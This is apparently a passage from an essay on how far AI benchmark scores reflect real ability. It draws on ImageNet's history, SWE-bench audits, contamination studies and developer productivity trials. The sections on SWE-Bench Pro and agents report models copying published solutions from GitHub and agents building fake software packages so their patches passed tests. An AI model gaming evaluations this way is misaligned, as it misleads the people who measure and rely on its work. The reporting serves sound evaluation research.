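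Two models with the same score can react very differently to altered questions. *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (2026) tested whether models could work out what short programs do. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro both got about 99% of the original questions right, but on altered versions GPT-5.2 lost about a fifth of its accuracy and Gemini 3 Pro lost none. Extra reasoning doesn't always help. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 had almost the same accuracy on clean text with and without its thinking mode. When the prompt contained simulated typing errors, accuracy in thinking mode fell by 14.7 points on average, a larger drop than for any other leading system in the comparison.

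Chen and colleagues disguised the projects in SWE-bench Verified to test for memorisation. They reworded the problem reports, renamed files and functions, reordered the code and rewrote parts of it without changing what it did. The problem to fix stayed the same. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved.

| Model | Original code | Disguised code |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8 | 66.8 |
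| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 56.7 | 42.3 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8 | 35.6 |
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6 | 36.2 |

Gemini was tested on only the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of memorisation, which may explain its larger drop in score. Renaming alone lowered each of the other models' scores by 6 to 7 points, and rewording the report lowered scores by at most 2. Chen and colleagues conclude that the models rely partly on remembered features of well-known projects.

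Renaming also removes useful information. Their system might turn "QuerySet" into "LedgerSuite", which would slow down a human newcomer too, since the original name describes what the code is for. To rule this out as the reason for the lower scores on the old tasks, the team disguised the 110 tasks from March 2026. GPT-5.4-mini solved 17.3% of them with or without the disguise, but that is only 19 tasks. If its success rate had fallen by about a quarter, as it did on the old tasks, it would have solved four or five fewer, and chance could easily hide a difference that small. The experiment suggests that the models probably rely on memory to some extent, but it doesn't measure that reliance well, and it covers only small or older models.

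Language models therefore share the image classifiers' problem to different degrees. Weaker models still lose a lot of accuracy when researchers change irrelevant details. The strongest models lose little on most changes, but they have individual weak spots that don't show up in their original scores.

### Audits of coding benchmarks

In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that o3, one of its earlier models, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required the fix to be written in a particular way. For example, correct solutions failed because the tests required a function called "get_annotation", a name that does not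 appear in the problem report. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the report did not describe.

The 82 faulty tasks make up 16% of the benchmark. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, had earlier estimated that 5 to 10% of the tasks were flawed, and its *SWE-bench Verified* page now carries the label "Flawed". Like Vasudevan and colleagues' panel for ImageNet, OpenAI's reviewers examined only tasks that a model had tended to fail, so they could find tests that were too strict but had little chance of finding tests that let wrong solutions pass.

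If nobody can solve the 82 tasks from the information provided, a model can legitimately score at most 83.6%. Yet GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them required a parameter called "edit_only", which the report didn't clearly specify, but the model's written reasoning referred from memory to a later version of the software that had introduced it. EVA-02 had similarly earned credit on ImageNet by reproducing incorrect labels.

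OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about each task for up to 15 turns. All three could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of the problem for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash did so from the task's ID alone. This shows that the models had seen some of the material, but OpenAI doesn't say how many points that added to their scores. Chen and colleagues report clear signs of leakage on more than 65% of tasks for every model they questioned. That figure includes cases where the model only named the right file or function, which a programmer who knows the project might guess. Models recalled parts of the fix or its tests on more than 18% of the tasks, which is harder to explain unless they had memorized them.

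OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, whose 731 public tasks require longer changes to the code. Five months later it withdrew the recommendation. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, the best models' pass rate had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, but about 30% of the tasks were broken.

Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) repaired the benchmark in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*. Their 23 engineers spent 404 hours on the problems that automated audits had flagged. When a flag led them to correct a task's description, another engineer who had not seen the original wrote a solution from the new text alone. The team kept the correction only if that solution passed. They repaired 391 tasks and discarded 89. The table sorts these 480 tasks by main defect and gives each defect's usual effect on scores.

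| Defect | Tasks | Usual effect on scores |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty grading program or software environment | 247 | Lower |
| Tests require something the description omits | 141 | Lower |
| Description contradicts the tests | 15 | Lower |
| Tests miss part of the work | 34 | Higher |
| Description gives away the solution | 22 | Higher |
| Other | 21 | Unclear |

Defects that can fail a correct solution outnumber those that make a task too easy by 403 to 56. The imbalance is partly superficial, because 223 of the repairs changed only technical grading files, and many of these may not have affected any result. But Claude Opus 5 solved all but four of the 642 tasks remaining in the repaired benchmark (99.4%), so defects in the test may have caused most of the apparent failures of its highest-scoring predecessors.

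Some of the gain could come from how the team found the defects. One of its audits looked at tasks that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 had failed, so repairs may have helped these two models in particular. This bias is probably small, because 161 of the 200 flags that engineers examined in the final round came from another audit, which compared the tasks' descriptions with their tests without running any solutions.

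Cheating had pushed scores in the opposite direction. In an earlier round, one leading model copied the published solution from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. When Dan and colleagues blocked access to GitHub, the model solved only 237 of these tasks, and the other 114 make up almost 16% of the benchmark. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

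Of all the checks, the audits most closely resemble what happened with ImageNet's labels. In both fields, reviewers found many more faults than the benchmarks' makers had expected, and the faults raised some scores and lowered others.

### Picture questions with part of the picture removed

Xiao and colleagues measured how well classifiers do on backgrounds alone. Lan, Walter and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing without Looking*, ran a similar control on vision-language models. Their main benchmark, POPE, asks yes-or-no questions about whether a certain object is in a picture. They tested seven open-weight models, each with at most 32 billion parameters.

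The models did little better than guessing without the picture, but they needed surprisingly little of it. A vision-language model turns a picture into a list of tokens, each mainly describing one patch. Deleting three quarters of the tokens at random lowered the accuracy of two of the models by only about 3 points. Tokens can also carry information about neighbouring patches, so the team damaged the pictures themselves as well, and accuracy again fell much less than the damage would suggest.

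In the most telling experiment, the researchers removed the object from pictures that contained it. They blacked out either its exact shape or the whole box around it, or used an image editor to replace it with something unrelated. The table shows how often, in per cent, five of the models still answered "yes".

| Model | Original | Outline blacked out | Box blacked out | Object replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
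| Qwen3-VL 32B | 96 | 90 | 74 | 35 |
| InternVL3 8B | 97 | 80 | 57 | 37 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 96 | 83 | 59 | 50 |
| Qwen3-VL 4B | 93 | 75 | 44 | 27 |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 97 | 87 | 71 | 63 |

The second column is weak evidence, because a black patch in the exact shape of a baseball glove still shows the glove's outline. Modern models are good at recognising silhouettes, and a person might answer "yes" too. An outline can't explain the results for replaced objects. The models still reported the original object in 27 to 63% of cases, presumably because the rest of the scene made it likely. Few models answered "unknown" even when they had no image to go on. When Lan and colleagues offered that answer and showed no picture, six of the seven models never chose it.

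Context thus misleads these models much as it misled ImageNet classifiers. The result may not extend to the largest commercial models, which the team didn't test. In *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors*, Murlidaran and Eckstein (2026) compared nine models from 2017 to 2025 with people who described the same scenes in a sentence. Half of the 200 pictures came from a standard collection, and half were film scenes with complicated social situations. On the film scenes, the older models did much worse than even the lowest-ranked human descriptions. The newest models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3, were about as accurate as the best human descriptions on both kinds of picture, which closed a gap between easy and hard scenes that had existed for years on this test. However, the newest models sometimes relied on different parts of the picture than people did. The scores were also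 based on a computed measure of similarity in meaning, which may favor fluent, typical descriptions.

### Trials with programmers

The best evidence on real use comes from programming. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, ran a randomised trial in early 2025. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for five years on average. The developers listed 246 tasks they wanted to do anyway, each taking about two hours. A simulated coin flip then decided for each task whether they could use AI. The trial estimated

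$$S = \frac{\text{average time with AI allowed}}{\text{average time without AI}} - 1,$$

so a negative value means that AI saves time.

The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had done so by 20%. But tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (confidence interval 2% to 39%). At that time, the best models could solve about half of SWE-bench Verified on their own. Becker and colleagues caution that the result applies to experts on large projects they know well, and that later models might speed up the same developers.

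That seems to have happened. For a second trial, which began in August 2025, METR (2026) collected data on more than 800 tasks from 57 developers. The ten who had also taken part in the first trial now needed 18% less time with AI, and the new recruits needed 4% less. Both confidence intervals include zero, but METR thinks the true savings were probably larger, because between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had kept some tasks out of the trial that they didn't want to do without AI. For example, if AI halves the time for three of ten equally long tasks and makes no difference to the rest, it saves 15% overall, but a trial without those three tasks would show no saving.

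Surveys avoid this problem but depend on people's impressions, which were wrong in the first trial. Respondents to a METR (2026) survey estimated that AI had doubled the value of their work by March 2026. METR's staff, who knew about the earlier misjudgement, gave the lowest estimates of any group.

METR (2026) separately studied whether patches that pass the tests are good enough to use. Four maintainers of projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 patches by five models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5. The reviewers didn't know whether a person or a model had written a patch. They also reviewed 47 of the original human fixes, which their projects had accepted years before, and approved only 68% of them. METR therefore divided the models' approval rates by 0.68, so a 34% approval rate counts as 50% of the human standard.

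Even on this adjusted scale, the models scored 24 points lower with the maintainers than with the automatic tests. Maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the tests. Some rejected patches were only untidy or ignored the project's conventions, but others broke other parts of the program or failed to fix the problem. METR notes that human programmers normally get to revise their work after a review, while the models had one attempt. The gap therefore measures how far a passing patch is from a finished one more than it measures a limit of the models.

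These studies include the human comparison that was missing for the pneumonia and camera-trap networks. Like the vision results, they show that a benchmark score can greatly overstate how much a system helps in practice. But the second trial also shows that a finding about usefulness can quickly go out of date.

### Where the comparison fails

ImageNet classifiers were trained on the same 1.2 million photographs, so researchers could tell which images were new to them. Companies rarely publish their language models' training data, which includes much of the public internet. Researchers have no single dataset against which to define a shift. There is also no equivalent of the line that Taori and colleagues fitted to standard ImageNet networks, because no large group of leading language models has been trained on the same data.

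Contamination replaces adaptive overfitting as the main threat to the scores, and it can do more damage. Suppose a model has memorised the answers to a share $c$ of the tasks and can solve a share $a$ of the others. Its score is

$$c + (1-c)\,a,$$

which exceeds its true ability $a$ by $c(1-a)$. With $a = 60\%$ and $c = 20\%$, the score is 68%, eight points too high. In the earlier example of 1,000 independent classifiers, picking the luckiest one added only 0.6 points. Moreover, ImageNet's replications hardly changed the ranking of the networks, but contamination can. An equally able model that had not seen the answers would score 60%, and a fresh test would show the two to be equal.

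Researchers can limit contamination by writing tasks whose solutions never appear in public. According to *SWE-at-Scale*, the benchmark DeepSWE contains 113 such tasks. This protection weakens once the tasks circulate. Dan and colleagues acknowledge that blocking the internet during a test does not stop a model from using what it memorised in training.

Language benchmarks are also replaced much sooner than ImageNet, whose classes have stayed the same since 2012. OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified in August 2024 and gave it up 18 months later, then stopped supporting its successor within five months. METR (2026) reported in February that its expanded set of tasks was already nearly too easy. Researchers have less time to tune their models to each test, but they also can't collect a decade of results on it, as Recht and colleagues could. Some groups therefore keep working on a benchmark after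 models have mastered it. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) corrected CORE-Bench, which asks models to reproduce the results of scientific papers, and added 19 tasks, mostly from fields it had not covered, to check whether high scores carry over.

Language models also differ from classifiers because they now work as agents, which use tools over many steps. A classifier gives one answer and can't look up the label, while an agent can search, test its work and try again, so it depends less on familiar cues. On one disguised task in Chen and colleagues' study, an agent took 217 steps instead of 37 but submitted the same fix. Tools also give agents new ways to cheat. When Dan and colleagues cut off the internet, some agents built fake versions of software packages they couldn't download, and their patches passed until the team re-ran the tests on a clean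 copy of the project.

An agent's score depends partly on the software around it, known as a scaffold. The open-weight model Inkling solved between 84% and 92% of SWE-Bench Pro V2, depending on which of three scaffolds it used. For two other models, the choice of scaffold changed the score by less than two points.

Finally, language models have done things that no benchmark score had shown they could do. In autumn 2026, models found proofs of open mathematical problems, and computers checked every step. The models could not have memorised the solutions, because nobody had published any, and they could not have succeeded by matching errors in an answer key, because there was none. Image classifiers never had a comparable demonstration, because people already know what is in a photograph.

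Proving one theorem shows that a system can succeed at least once, but not how many similar problems it would fail to solve. A benchmark estimates how often it succeeds.

### Two readings of ImageNet's history

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, have warned against using exam scores to measure professional ability. *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark* (2025) quotes their remark about language models that pass the bar exam: "It's not like a lawyer's job is to answer bar exam questions all day."

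ImageNet's history supports this warning. People who pass a hard exam can usually do many easier things that it doesn't test, but the same can't be assumed of machines. A network that could tell apart 120 breeds of dog still missed sunglasses on a distant person, and classifiers that beat Karpathy's score in 2015 lost accuracy on chairs photographed from unusual angles. The maintainers' rejections show a similar gap for language models, even though SWE-bench consists of real work rather than exam questions. Many benchmarks also lack an agreed definition of the ability they test. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) cites a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, more than half of which used a disputed definition or none.

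The warning is weaker than it seems because specific failures often don't last. Networks' accuracy on ObjectNet rose from about 30% to 88% in seven years, and the irrelevant clauses that confused language models in 2024 no longer confuse the better ones. It would have been wrong to conclude from the early failures that such systems would never cope with unusual pictures or distracting remarks.

Moritz Hardt and Benjamin Recht take a more reassuring view in their machine learning textbook, *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), which describes benchmarks as central to the recent progress of deep learning. According to a summary in *Position* (2025), Hardt has since argued that benchmarks work because they rank models reliably, even though the accuracy figures don't carry over. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) reaches a similar view of what ImageNet scores can support.

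The evidence for this is strong in vision. Models ranked in almost the same order on ImageNetV2 as on ImageNet, and nine network designs kept exactly the same order on ImageNot, which has entirely different classes. A researcher who followed ImageNet's ranking from AlexNet to ResNet and beyond was following real improvements. Something similar seems true of language models when their scores differ widely. As coding scores rose between METR's two trials, the estimated effect of AI on the same group of developers changed from a slowdown to a likely speedup.

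Rankings in vision held best among models with the same training data, but developers of language models all use different data. *Position* raises this objection to applying Hardt's argument to language models. The clearest example from vision is CLIP, which matched a ResNet on ImageNet but scored 40 points higher on ObjectNet. Coding agents show the same pattern. Dan and colleagues set aside 51 of their tasks that were hard for several families of models. GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash were level on the other 591 tasks, but Astra solved 46 of the hard ones and Gemini solved 30. Their overall scores, 96.9% and 94.9%, differed by only two points.

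The two readings mostly concern different claims, and both can be right. Hardt and Recht's evidence supports using a benchmark to tell which of two models is better when their scores clearly differ. Narayanan and Kapoor reject the inference that a model scoring 90% will complete 90% of real tasks, which Hardt and Recht's evidence doesn't support either.

### Whether scores overstated or understated ability

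ImageNet scores overstated how accurate a classifier would be on other people's photographs, and comparisons with a single human annotator made this worse. But the scores also understated classifiers' abilities and progress. Top-1 scoring marked many correct answers wrong, accuracy improved at least as fast on new pictures as on ImageNet, and ImageNet accuracy did not reflect how much CLIP had gained from its more varied training pictures.

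Coding scores have the same mixture of errors, sometimes within one benchmark. On SWE-Bench Pro, a model got credit for solutions it had copied, while faulty tests rejected correct solutions. The net effect depends on how often a model copies and how many of the faulty tasks it would otherwise have solved, so no single adjustment would correct every model's published score.

Whether benchmark scores are too high or too low also depends on the claim. They have tended to overstate how much of a model's work is ready to use, as the maintainers' reviews show. But they can understate the most a model can do, because a test contains only problems that its makers know how to mark and often allows a single attempt. For example, no score on a test of already solved problems could have shown that models would prove open ones.
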